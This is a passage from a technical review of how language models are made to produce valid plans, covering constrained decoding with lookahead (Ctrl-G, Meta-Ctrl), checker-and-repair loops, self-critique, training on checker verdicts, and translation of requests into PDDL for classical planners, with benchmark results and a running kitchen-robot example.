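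Llama wrote the correct goal 6.3% of the time unaided, 8.6% with a grammar mask and 41.9% with the full method and ten particles. Correcting the weights for the mask's distortion made no significant difference on this task, but adding the simulation greatly improved accuracy even without the correction. The correction never reduced accuracy on the four kinds of task Loula and colleagues tested, but it usually added little. They suggest that distortion may be milder in formal languages than in ordinary prose.

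The method has to run the language model on every particle, although a graphics processor can process the particles together. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

### Ctrl-G: estimating success with a simpler model

Sequential Monte Carlo detects a bad choice only after making it. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ctrl-G, which estimates F before choosing. It uses the exception for models with a limited number of internal states.

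A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a model of text that is always in one of h hidden states. The probabilities of the current token and the next hidden state depend only on the current hidden state. To make an HMM imitate a language model, Zhang and colleagues train it on samples of that model's output. For a language model with seven billion parameters, they used five million samples and an HMM with h = 32,768, which has about two billion parameters.

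An automaton expresses the constraint. Let B_t(z, s) be the HMM's probability that the automaton will accept the finished text of n tokens, given that after t tokens the HMM is in hidden state z and the automaton is in state s. At the end, B_n(z, s) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Before generation starts, the program works backwards from there:

B_t(z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · Σᵥ p(v | z′) · B_{t+1}(z′, δ(s, v))

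Here δ(s, v) is the automaton's state after it reads token v. During generation, the program averages B over the hidden states, weighted by how likely each is given the text so far. This average is the lookahead, F̂, and the next token comes from

q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) · F̂(xv)

A whole output requires O(n·m·h²) operations, where m is the number of transitions in the automaton. Doubling the number of hidden states, h, therefore quadruples the computation.

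If no acceptable text can follow a token within the remaining length, F̂ is zero, so the program never chooses that token. A poor HMM can make the plan worse but can't make it unacceptable. Because the calculation includes the length limit, a token cap can't cut the plan short, which can happen with an ordinary mask.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a sentence had to end with "in the park". Under a plain mask, the model wrote about something unrelated and tacked the phrase on. With Ctrl-G, it wrote about a man and a woman walking in the park.

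Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, combined an HMM with sequential Monte Carlo and measured how much computing time each part takes. With Llama 3.1 8B, generation took 1.08 times as long with an ordinary mask, 1.10 times with a mask that also respects the token cap, and between 3.1 and 10.2 times with the HMM, depending on its size. Collecting the samples and training the HMM took a few GPU-hours and only has to be done once.

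The gains were small. On function calls with 16 particles, the largest HMM raised accuracy from 69.7% with the ordinary mask to 71.6%. On database queries with four particles, the HMM raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.9%. But with a single particle, the HMM lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2%, since there were no other particles to compensate for a poor estimate.

In these tasks, the rules mainly concern the form of the text, and the model usually satisfies them anyway. Requiring a plan to satisfy every precondition and reach its goal excludes nearly everything a small model would write, so looking ahead should matter more in planning.

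### Meta-Ctrl: separating spelling from actions

To use Ctrl-G for planning, a developer needs an automaton that accepts only successful plans. It has to track both the position in the text, token by token, and the state of the world, such as what the robot is holding and which doors are open. If tracking the text takes 100 automaton states and the world has five states, as in the kitchen example, the combined automaton may need 500, because any position in the text can occur with any state of the world.

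For a typical VirtualHome task, Yidou-Weng and colleagues calculate that the combined automaton would have 350 million states and that the backward calculation would need 107 terabytes of memory. Their method, Meta-Ctrl, uses two automata instead. One reads tokens and checks that the text is well formed. The other reads whole actions, such as open(dishwasher), and checks the preconditions, the order of the actions and the goal. Keeping them separate means their sizes are added instead of multiplied, for a total of 57,000 states. This reduces the memory needed to 1.6 gigabytes and cuts computation by a factor of about 1,900.

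Both automata affect the choice of each token. If the model has completed the actions a₁, …, aₖ and is partway through writing another, the lookahead is

F(x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(text well formed | x, a) · p(actions succeed | a₁, …, aₖ, a)

The sum covers every action a that the unfinished text might become. In the kitchen, for example, "put-" could become put-in(cup, dishwasher) or put-down(cup). The first factor is the probability that the text becomes a. The other two are the probability that the whole text will be well formed and the probability that the whole sequence of actions will satisfy the preconditions and reach the goal.

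This split is exact because the token automaton permits only one token sequence for each action. Otherwise, the model could write the same action with different token sequences and give different probabilities to the actions that follow each one, so the program would have to store which sequence the model had used. With one sequence per action, the list of actions determines the text, so the text adds no information about what the model will do next.

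The probabilities in the formula are still estimates, which Meta-Ctrl gets from two HMMs, one for tokens and one for actions, each with 128 hidden states. Meta-Ctrl also decodes greedily, always taking the token with the highest combined score, so its plan is not a sample from the model's distribution over acceptable plans.

The backward calculation also determines whether the goal can still be reached from each state within the 40 actions that Meta-Ctrl allows. Planning can still be hard for Meta-Ctrl, because the number of states in the action automaton can grow exponentially with the number of object properties it tracks. The number of states was manageable in these household scenes, where building both automata took about three seconds per task and generation then ran as fast as without constraints.

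### What looking ahead added

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Meta-Ctrl in VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR on two kinds of task. In action sequencing, the model writes the actions. In subgoal decomposition, it writes an ordered list of facts to make true, such as a lamp being plugged in and then being on. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | VirtualHome actions | VirtualHome subgoals | BEHAVIOR actions | BEHAVIOR subgoals |
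|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3% | 48.8% | 10% | 22% |
| Model with syntax mask | 1.4% | 0.0% | 12% | 19% |
| Search without a language model | 83.8% | 72.5% | 31% | 52% |
| Model with mask from both automata | 81.7% | 88.7% | 33% | 38% |
| Model with uniform lookahead | 90.7% | 88.4% | 36% | 41% |
| Model with trained lookahead (full Meta-Ctrl) | 90.4% | 89.9% | 34% | 36% |

With the syntax mask alone, the model did far worse in VirtualHome, although nearly all of its plans ran to the end. When one subgoal task was to turn on a light, the model wrote only that the character should be next to the light, which was already true, and then stopped. The simulator accepted this plan because nothing in it could fail. In full Meta-Ctrl, the action automaton allows the end token only once the goals it encodes hold, so the model went on to have the light plugged in and switched on.

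Most of the improvement over the model alone came from the action automaton. The search without a language model tries every short action sequence, then longer ones, until the automaton accepts one. It solved 83.8% of the VirtualHome action tasks, slightly more than the language model did with a mask built from the same automata. None of these methods reached 100%, because the automata don't match the simulators perfectly.

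Looking ahead raised success on the VirtualHome action tasks by another nine points. Uniform lookahead needs no training because it treats every possible future action as equally likely. In the kitchen, with a limit of five actions, a random continuation reaches the goal with probability 17/256 after "open" and 1/256 after "grab". Multiplying these by the model's probabilities of 0.2 for "open" and 0.8 for "grab" gives "open" a share of 81%. This is close to the correct 82% only by coincidence, since the calculation ignores the model's probabilities for later actions. Uniform lookahead is a planning heuristic that favors actions leaving many short routes to the goal.

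The trained lookahead is designed to reproduce the language model's own preferences, but it did no better overall. Yidou-Weng and colleagues explain that some tasks require actions, such as plugging in an appliance, that never appeared in about 100 million tokens of the model's unconstrained output. An HMM that imitates the model faithfully gives these actions almost no probability, so it penalizes steps that the plan needs. Correcting a mask's distortion therefore helps only insofar as the model's own preferences are good. In these tests, guidance towards the goal seems to have mattered more.

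The language model's contribution varied. Full Meta-Ctrl beat the search without a language model by about 7 points on VirtualHome actions and 17 on VirtualHome subgoals, which Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute to the model's common sense about which objects to use and in what order. On BEHAVIOR actions, the difference was only three tasks out of 100. On BEHAVIOR subgoals, the search without a language model scored 52% and Meta-Ctrl scored 36%, although the two methods' plans ran to the end about equally often. Training the HMM on more varied samples raised Meta-Ctrl's score there to 42%.

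Changing the language model made little difference on VirtualHome actions. Qwen3-8B solved 50.8% of the tasks alone and 90.7% with the uniform lookahead, the same as Llama. Gemma 3 12B went from 47.5% to 89.4%. The larger gpt-oss-20B solved 74.4% alone but only 86.6% with Meta-Ctrl, below the much weaker Llama.

Scores in BEHAVIOR stayed low, partly because the prompts leave out many preconditions, even though 89% of Llama's action plans ran to the end with Meta-Ctrl. Fast Downward did worse still, although it had the benchmark's complete PDDL domain. It solved nearly every PDDL problem, but its plans succeeded on only 47.2% of the action tasks in VirtualHome and 13% in BEHAVIOR, because the PDDL did not fully match the environment in which the plans ran.

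### Comparisons with stronger models

On VirtualHome action sequencing, Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl beat every model on the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' *Embodied Agent Interface*. The best of those models, Mistral Large, scored 78.4%, and o1-preview scored 65.2%. But the leaderboard dates from 2024, and even then o1-preview solved 81% of the BEHAVIOR action tasks, compared with 34% for Llama with Meta-Ctrl.

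Yidou-Weng and colleagues also ran nine newer models without constraints. On VirtualHome actions, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 2.5 points of Meta-Ctrl, a difference that could be due to chance. On BEHAVIOR actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 84%. Averaged over the four kinds of task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, compared with 62.6% for Llama with Meta-Ctrl.

Another test used 100 household tasks from WAH-NL, a set that *LoTa-Bench* (2024) created by adding written instructions to an earlier benchmark. On its own, Llama 3.1 8B completed none of them, and only 1% of its plans ran to the end. A syntax mask changed neither figure. With Meta-Ctrl, every plan ran to the end and 47% completed the task. The automaton certifies only the goals it encodes, so a plan it accepts can still fail to complete the task.

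Meta-Ctrl's plans achieved 70.5% of the individual subgoals in these tasks. The best earlier system, STEP, which could react to the results of its actions, achieved 62.0%, and GPT-4 achieved 34.2%. However, the earlier systems had to work out the goal from an instruction in ordinary English, while Meta-Ctrl received the exact goals in symbolic form (oracle goals), and the simulators were also different. The comparison therefore does not show that Meta-Ctrl plans better than GPT-4. The gain over Llama alone in the same setting is stronger evidence that Meta-Ctrl helps.

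Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested Meta-Ctrl on a real robot arm, with 20 trials each of putting a donut in a canister, picking up a green block from under another object, and stacking dishes by size. All 60 plans were valid and reached the goal according to the automaton, as the method guarantees, and the arm completed 51 of them. Of the nine failures, four came from the vision system and five from grasping or moving the objects. Llama 3 8B alone produced 3 acceptable plans in 60 attempts, and the arm completed 2. The trials did not compare Meta-Ctrl with a stronger model or a simpler mask, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

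## Checking finished plans and returning the errors

Masks, guided search and lookahead all need the model's token probabilities, and companies that sell access to closed models often return only text. A developer can instead let such a model write a whole plan, run a plan checker on it, and send any error back as text with a request for a new plan. The loop ends when a plan passes the check or after a set number of rounds.

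The usual checker is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. It simulates the plan using the PDDL files, stops at the first inapplicable action, and reports the step and the missing facts. If every action is applicable, it checks whether the plan reaches the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran VAL on plans from four older models, including GPT-4o, and found an inapplicable action in 89% of the plans that failed, so the checker can usually point the model to a particular step.

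### Repairing a plan in the kitchen

Suppose the model proposes the plan grab(cup), open(dishwasher), put-in(cup, dishwasher). The checker stops at the second action, and the program returns an error to the model stating that step 2, open(dishwasher), is not applicable because hand-empty is false.

The model might respond by putting the door-opening step first, which gives the three-step plan that succeeds. It might instead make a smaller change and insert put-down(cup) before the failed step, making the plan grab, put down, open, put in. The checker now accepts the door-opening step but stops at step 4, because the robot is no longer holding the cup. If the model then adds a second grab, the plan succeeds in five steps. The checker accepts both successful plans because it tests only the preconditions and the goal.

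The second repair took two rounds because the checker stopped at the first error and so did not report later ones. An impossible action produces no successor state in which to test the rest of the plan. A long plan with several faults may therefore need several rounds.

### The LLM-Modulo proposal

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned this loop into a general design. They argued that language models cannot plan or check plans reliably but are good at suggesting candidate plans. A set of critics examines each candidate. Hard critics, such as VAL, test correctness, including timing and resource limits. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge things like style and the user's preferences. The program returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it.

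A critic can reject a plan without explanation, report one error, report all the errors it can find, or suggest a replacement for part of the plan. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt and can also vary the prompt to push the model towards a different kind of plan.

The design is sound if the hard critics are sound, no matter how poor the language model is. But it is complete only if the model eventually proposes a successful plan for every solvable problem, which nothing guarantees.

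Kambhampati and colleagues cited results from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), in which the feedback came from VAL. Within 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, but only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle as Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts. The new names don't affect VAL's checks, but the model seldom proposed a plan worth repairing.

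*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied the design to trip planning. The loop stopped when the plan passed every critic or after 10 rounds. Some critics checked firm limits such as the user's budget, and others checked common-sense requirements, such as whether the attractions were varied. The best earlier prompting methods had solved 0.7% of these tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the loop multiplied the success rate by about six, which would still leave it near 4%.

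They also conceded that a classical planner, where one applies, can use orders of magnitude less computation than the loop. They argued for the loop on tasks like trip planning, where the requirements are too varied to express in a planner's notation but a program can still test many of them one by one.

### Models as critics of their own plans

Early attempts to have language models check their own plans, which would remove the need for a formal world model in the loop, had discouraging results. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) found that self-critique produced worse plans than a sound external checker and attributes this to the model's poor checking. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) review the Blocksworld figures for GPT-4. Its first plan was correct on 40 of 100 problems. An external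 checker raised this to 88, while self-critique raised it to 55. When critiquing itself, GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 correct final plans and 38 of the 45 faulty ones, so about 41% of the plans it approved were wrong.

Later work got much better results by having the model imitate a checker. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the PDDL domain and told it to write out each action's preconditions, test them and write the resulting state before moving to the next action. If the model judged the plan wrong, it tried again with the failed plan and the criticism in its prompt, for up to 10 rounds. The table compares the success rates with those from the same loop with VAL as the checker.

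| Problems | First plan | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

The self-critique figures for 3–5 blocks and Mystery Blocksworld come from a majority vote among five critiques. A single critique gave 85.5% and 35.2%, respectively.

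Most of the improvement came from the instructions. On 1,000 problems with 3–7 blocks, success rose from about 56% to 79.5% with the full instructions. When the prompt left out the domain rules and the step-by-step procedure and only told the model to reason about the plan, success reached only 57.5%. The improvement also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, while Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

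Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found no benefit from a critic in their tests of agents that act one step at a time. A second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action, but the share of solvable tasks that ended in a violated precondition fell only from 67% to 66%. More agents ran out of turns, because each rejected proposal used a turn. This critic had only the information the agent had already looked up and could not query the state, whereas Bohnet and colleagues' critic had the complete rules and the starting state.

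Even in Bohnet and colleagues' tests, the most common error was accepting a faulty plan. A formal checker does not make this error, and it takes very little computation compared with a call to a language model, while voting among five critiques used about 14 model calls per problem. Self-critique is therefore most useful where nobody has written a world model, which Bohnet and colleagues point out is true of most planning tasks.

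### Checking each action as the model proposes it

Checking a plan only after it is complete wastes effort if the second of 12 actions is impossible. *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SymPlanner, which checks actions one at a time. The language model proposes several next actions, and a simulator tries each in the current state. If an action is not applicable, the model receives an error message and proposes a replacement, up to a fixed number of retries. A model then compares the resulting partial plans in pairs, and the program extends the best three.

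Xiong and colleagues tested this on Blocksworld problems of different lengths, with 20 for each length. The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1. RAP is an earlier method that uses Monte Carlo tree search.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps | 12 steps | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning with four examples | 50% | 35% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 25.0% |
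| RAP | 95% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |
| SymPlanner | 75% | 45% | 60% | 50% | 35% | 60% | 54.2% |

SymPlanner's advantage is largest on long problems, but the comparison exaggerates it. RAP could search only six levels deep, which probably explains why it solved no problems that needed more than six steps, while SymPlanner could write up to 16 steps. The written-reasoning baseline also could not retry after a failure.

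In the ablations that Xiong and colleagues report, replacing invalid actions mattered most. Without it, GPT-4.1's success fell from 54.2% to 20.8%, because the program dropped every branch that began with an inapplicable action. Without the symbolic simulator, success fell to 46.7%. A simulator that can test an action can usually also list the applicable ones, so a program could avoid many of these replacements by putting that list in the prompt.

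Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools to control the simulator. The model could see the current state, list the applicable actions, take one of them or return to the start. For comparison, the same model wrote complete plans and started again after each failure, without being told what had gone wrong. Both methods had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld problems.

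| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, retried without feedback | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Step-by-step simulation | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | None |

The simulator used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem and solved three more problems, a difference that could easily be chance because each method was run only once. Göbel and colleagues attribute this result to feedback that confirmed an action was applicable but did not measure progress. In the kitchen, for example, the simulator would confirm grab(cup) without indicating that opening the door first was better. Six times, Haiku stopped after wrongly or prematurely declaring the problem impossible. Retrying whole plans solved four of those six problems. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, like the heuristics that guide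 tree search, but did not test this.

The two studies also used different baselines. SymPlanner was compared with methods that mostly could not retry, while Göbel and colleagues let the baseline retry until time ran out. Some of SymPlanner's gain may therefore come from having more attempts.

A tool also helps only if the model uses it. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gives agents a tool that checks a complete plan and reports the first incorrect action with an explanation in plain language. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that their agents looked up the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. They concluded that the surrounding program should run the check every time. The program could then return an error message for each impossible action, though they left open whether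 the agents would recover.

### How many attempts to expect

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let K be the number of attempts up to the first success. The loop reaches attempt k only if the first k − 1 attempts all fail, so P(K ≥ k) = (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding these probabilities for every k gives the expected number of attempts:

E[K] = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

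If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.4, as GPT-4's first plans might suggest, the loop should need 2.5 attempts on average and succeed within 15 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. The published loop reached only 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds.

One reason for the difference is that some problems are harder than others. If half the problems have a p of 0.79 and the other half have a p of 0.01, the average is still 0.4, but the expected number of attempts is about 51. The easy problems are usually solved almost at once, but most of the hard ones are still unsolved after 15 attempts, so only 57% of all the problems yield a success by then.

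Göbel and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When Haiku retried whole plans, the median number of attempts was two on the problems it solved and 15 on the 37 it did not. If each attempt had a 0.3 probability of success, a run of 15 failures would occur on about one problem in 210. In the experiment, it occurred on at least 19 of 102.

When the loop returns errors, attempts on a single problem are not independent, because each new prompt includes the previous plan and its error. These may lead the model to the right correction or keep it patching a bad plan. Without feedback, greedy decoding would produce the same failed plan every time, so the loop would need some randomness to make progress.

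Researchers disagree about how much the content of the errors helps. Göbel and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed most of the gain from repeated prompting to the extra samples, from which the checker picked the good ones. Their baseline solved almost two-thirds of the problems without returning any errors. SymPlanner's results seem to show that the content does matter, but its corrections also gave the model extra attempts, so the results do not separate the two effects. A test that separated them would give two versions of the same system an equal number of attempts and return the errors in only one.

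A program can also make its attempts in parallel and keep a plan that passes. With N independent samples, the improvement over a single sample is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − p

Checking and resampling can raise the success rate by at most 1 − p, where p is the success rate of a single sample. With eight independent samples, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would rise to 83%, a gain of 63 points, while one that already succeeds 95% of the time could gain at most five. Resampling can therefore add less as the first sample improves, although the check still catches the remaining errors.

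If several plans pass the check, the program needs another way to choose. It could take the shortest or have a model compare them, as SymPlanner does with its completed plans. For example, a checker would reject every plan that puts the cup into a closed dishwasher, and the program could then choose a three-step plan over a five-step one. The check should come first so that a model cannot select an impossible plan. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) notes that earlier robot systems generally relied on one kind of validator, such as a symbolic solver or a language model acting as judge.

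### Retrying compared with masking

The loop leaves the model free to reason in any format before it gives the plan. It can also test whether the finished plan reaches the goal, without predicting which partial plans can still reach it. A state-dependent mask can make every plan valid in a single pass, but the model or a search must still find a plan that reaches the goal.

However, the loop has no built-in bound on retries. It can guarantee that every plan it returns succeeds in the world model, but it may return nothing. If a task is impossible, p is zero and the loop always runs to whatever retry limit is set, because rejecting plans doesn't show that no valid plan exists. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, the models themselves identified an impossible task in only 32 of 360 episodes.

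A developer therefore has to choose a limit and decide what happens when the loop reaches it. In Bohnet and colleagues' tests, much of the gain came in the first round of criticism, so a low limit may lose little. But one repair can be too few. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, a version that checked gpt-oss-20b's plan and allowed one repair scored 64.4 on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, compared with 81.2 when a symbolic search wrote the plans.

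Each retry also requires a whole new plan unless the program saves part of the old one. *SAGE* (2026) divides a plan into subgoals and, when a check fails, has the model rewrite only the rest of the subgoal that failed. Its checker uses hand-written rules for one set of actions, so it needs no PDDL file but would need new rules for a different robot. *SafeInferCom* (2026) checks candidate plans while the model is still generating, an approach between masking and checking the finished plan.

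An agent whose plan passes a check may still break rules when it acts. *Soteria* (2026) tested this on τ²-Airline, in which an agent handles simulated customers' requests to an airline. Checking the plans reduced rule violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with a Gemini model. Success rose from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 32% with Gemini. Dividing the work into smaller plans increased the number that passed the check from 38 to 65. Most of the reduction in violations came from then adding a monitor that enforced the rules during execution. It eliminated the remaining violations, and success reached 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and 62% with Gemini.

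### Training on the checker's verdicts

A checker can also help train a model to make fewer errors in its first plan. The simplest way, which Kambhampati and colleagues recommended, is to train the model on the plans that pass.

PDDL-Instruct trains the model on the reasoning as well as the plan. After initial training on planning problems, the model learns to write out a chain of logical steps that justifies each action. Feedback from a checker, either a bare verdict or a detailed account of the error, guides further training. *SAGE* cites a success rate of up to 94% for this method on classical planning domains, but this figure does not show how the model would do on a domain absent from its training.

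Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested unseen domains directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on problems from 10 planning domains. One version learned by imitating plans from a classical planner. Another began with one pass of this training, using a more compact way of writing plans, and then switched to reinforcement learning, in which VAL's verdict on the model's own plans determined the reward:

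| VAL's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| Every action is applicable, but the plan misses the goal | +0.1 |
| The plan is malformed or fails in another way | 0 |
| A precondition fails | −0.1 |

For each problem, the model wrote three plans, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If the rewards were 1.0, 0.1 and −0.1, the average would be 0.33, so training would favor only the first plan. If all three plans failed in the same way, their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from them. The untrained model almost never earned a useful reward, so Belcamino and colleagues began with imitation.

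On new problems from the 10 familiar domains, the model trained with rewards succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% after three passes of imitation. Training with rewards took fewer passes through the data, but each pass took about five times as long because the model had to write and check several plans per problem. The effect of rewards varied widely by domain. Compared with imitation in the same compact format, rewards raised success on Blocksworld from 4% to 92% but lowered it from 62% to 14% on Parking, a puzzle about rearranging cars.

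On 500 problems from two unseen domains, every version of the model scored 0%. The plans were well formed and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. In a separate test, Belcamino and colleagues replaced all the names with arbitrary symbols during both training and testing. Average success on familiar domains fell to 71.4%, and in one domain it fell from 98% to zero, which suggests the model relied partly on the names. The study used one small model and only 10 training domains, so a larger model with more varied training might transfer better.

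## Translating the task for a classical planner

Belcamino and colleagues' small models failed completely in domains they had not been trained on. A classical planner needs no training and can work in any domain described in PDDL. An engineer can write the domain file once for each robot or set of tools, but every request also needs its own problem file, and few users could write one. Many systems therefore use a language model to translate the request into a problem file and a classical planner to find the steps.

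### LLM+P in the kitchen

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, set out the basic method. It assumes that an expert has already written the domain file. The language model's prompt contains one worked example, which pairs a simple task description with its problem file, followed by the new task. In the kitchen, the description might explain that the robot's one hand is empty, that a cup is on the counter and the dishwasher is closed, and that the cup should go in the dishwasher. The model should then write this file:

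```
(define (problem load-cup)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects cup - item
            dishwasher - container)
  (:init (hand-empty)
         (on-counter cup)
         (is-closed dishwasher))
  (:goal (in cup dishwasher)))
```

The program passes both files to Fast Downward, which returns the plan open(dishwasher), grab(cup), put-in(cup, dishwasher). The language model turns this plan back into English, or the program sends it straight to the robot. The language model never chooses an action, so its tendency to put grab(cup) before open(dishwasher) doesn't affect the plan.

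Without the worked example, GPT-4 wrote a Blocksworld file that looked correct but used an invented fact, "empty", and omitted that the bottom block was on the table. The method solved none of the 20 tasks in any of the seven domains without an example. The table compares its success rates when given an example to those of GPT-4 writing plans directly with an example plan in its prompt.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P, any successful plan | LLM+P, optimal plan |
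|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Storage (stacking crates) | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 90% | 10% |

The last two columns differ because the planner had 200 seconds per task, and proving that a plan was optimal often took longer. Most of the other failures came from errors in the problem file. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out which tiles are next to each other, so the robots could not move and the planner found no plan.

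### A valid plan for the wrong problem

The planner reports an error if the file is unsolvable, but not if the file is solvable and misdescribes the world. Suppose the model writes is-open(dishwasher) when the dishwasher is closed. The planner returns grab(cup), put-in(cup, dishwasher), which reaches the goal according to the file. In the real kitchen, the robot pushes the cup against a closed door. A plan checker cannot catch this mistake, because it simulates the plan from the same wrong starting state.

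Errors in the goal can be even harder to notice. If two cups are on the counter and the user wants both loaded, the model might list only the first in the goal. The robot then carries out every step without trouble but leaves the second cup on the counter.

To measure such errors, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, compared each generated problem file with a correct one. Two files for the same domain are equivalent if some one-to-one renaming f of the objects gives

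f(s₀) = s₀′ and {f(s) : s ∈ G} = G′

where s₀ and G are the starting state and the set of goal states in one file, and s₀′ and G′ are those in the other. Comparing the text of the two goals is not enough, because different goals can describe the same states. In the kitchen with one cup, the cup can be in the dishwasher only when the door is open and the hand is empty, so adding those two facts to the goal changes nothing. The *Planetarium* program first adds to each goal every fact that must hold whenever the robot reaches it. It then turns both files into graphs of objects and facts and tests whether the graphs have the same structure.

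When GPT-4o wrote problem files for three domains, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. About 70% of the files therefore gave the planner a solvable problem that was different from the one described.

### How reliable the translation is now

Newer models have almost eliminated this gap on the same kind of task. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three models on 60 problems from *Planetarium*. Their program accepted a problem file if it parsed, used the domain's facts and types correctly, led to a plan that VAL confirmed, and passed a review by a language model. Otherwise it returned the errors, and the tested model could revise the file up to twice. They repeated the procedure on 60 tasks in which actions take time or change numbers and the file must also state a quantity to minimize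 or maximize. The table gives results with one worked example in the prompt.

| Model | *Planetarium* problems, correct | Tasks with time or numbers, accepted | Tasks with time or numbers, same as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.7% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

The last column uses a stricter test than the first. After renaming, every object, starting value and goal fact must match the reference file, along with the quantity to optimize. A file that fails this test may still describe the task faithfully, so the low figures do not show that most of the accepted files were wrong. But the mismatches included missing starting values and missing or incorrect quantities to optimize, which can change the plan. If the user wants the cheapest delivery route and the file omits the cost, the planner may return an expensive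 one.

Of these checks, only the critic compares the file with the request, and it was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. False rejections may explain why revision sometimes made results worse. When the prompt contained no worked example, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference in three other domains, including Logistics, fell from 66.7% before revision to 56.7% after.

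If sensors or other software supply the starting state, the language model only has to write the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from goals that the domain file could not express well.

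### Short requests that need long files

A problem file has to list every relevant fact, so it grows with the number of objects. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct problem file every time, even for 100 blocks. When it wrote the plan itself, its success rate was 20% or lower by 30 blocks.

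These scores overstate how often a robot would have received a plan. The planner ran out of time on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the generated file matched the reference. For the largest problems, planning time had replaced translation as the main obstacle.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model that does not reason before it answers, scored above 70% with up to 80 blocks but only 30% with 100. It often added false facts to the starting state or left out part of the goal. Giving it the description one sentence at a time and having it write one line of PDDL for each sentence raised its score with 100 blocks to 100%.

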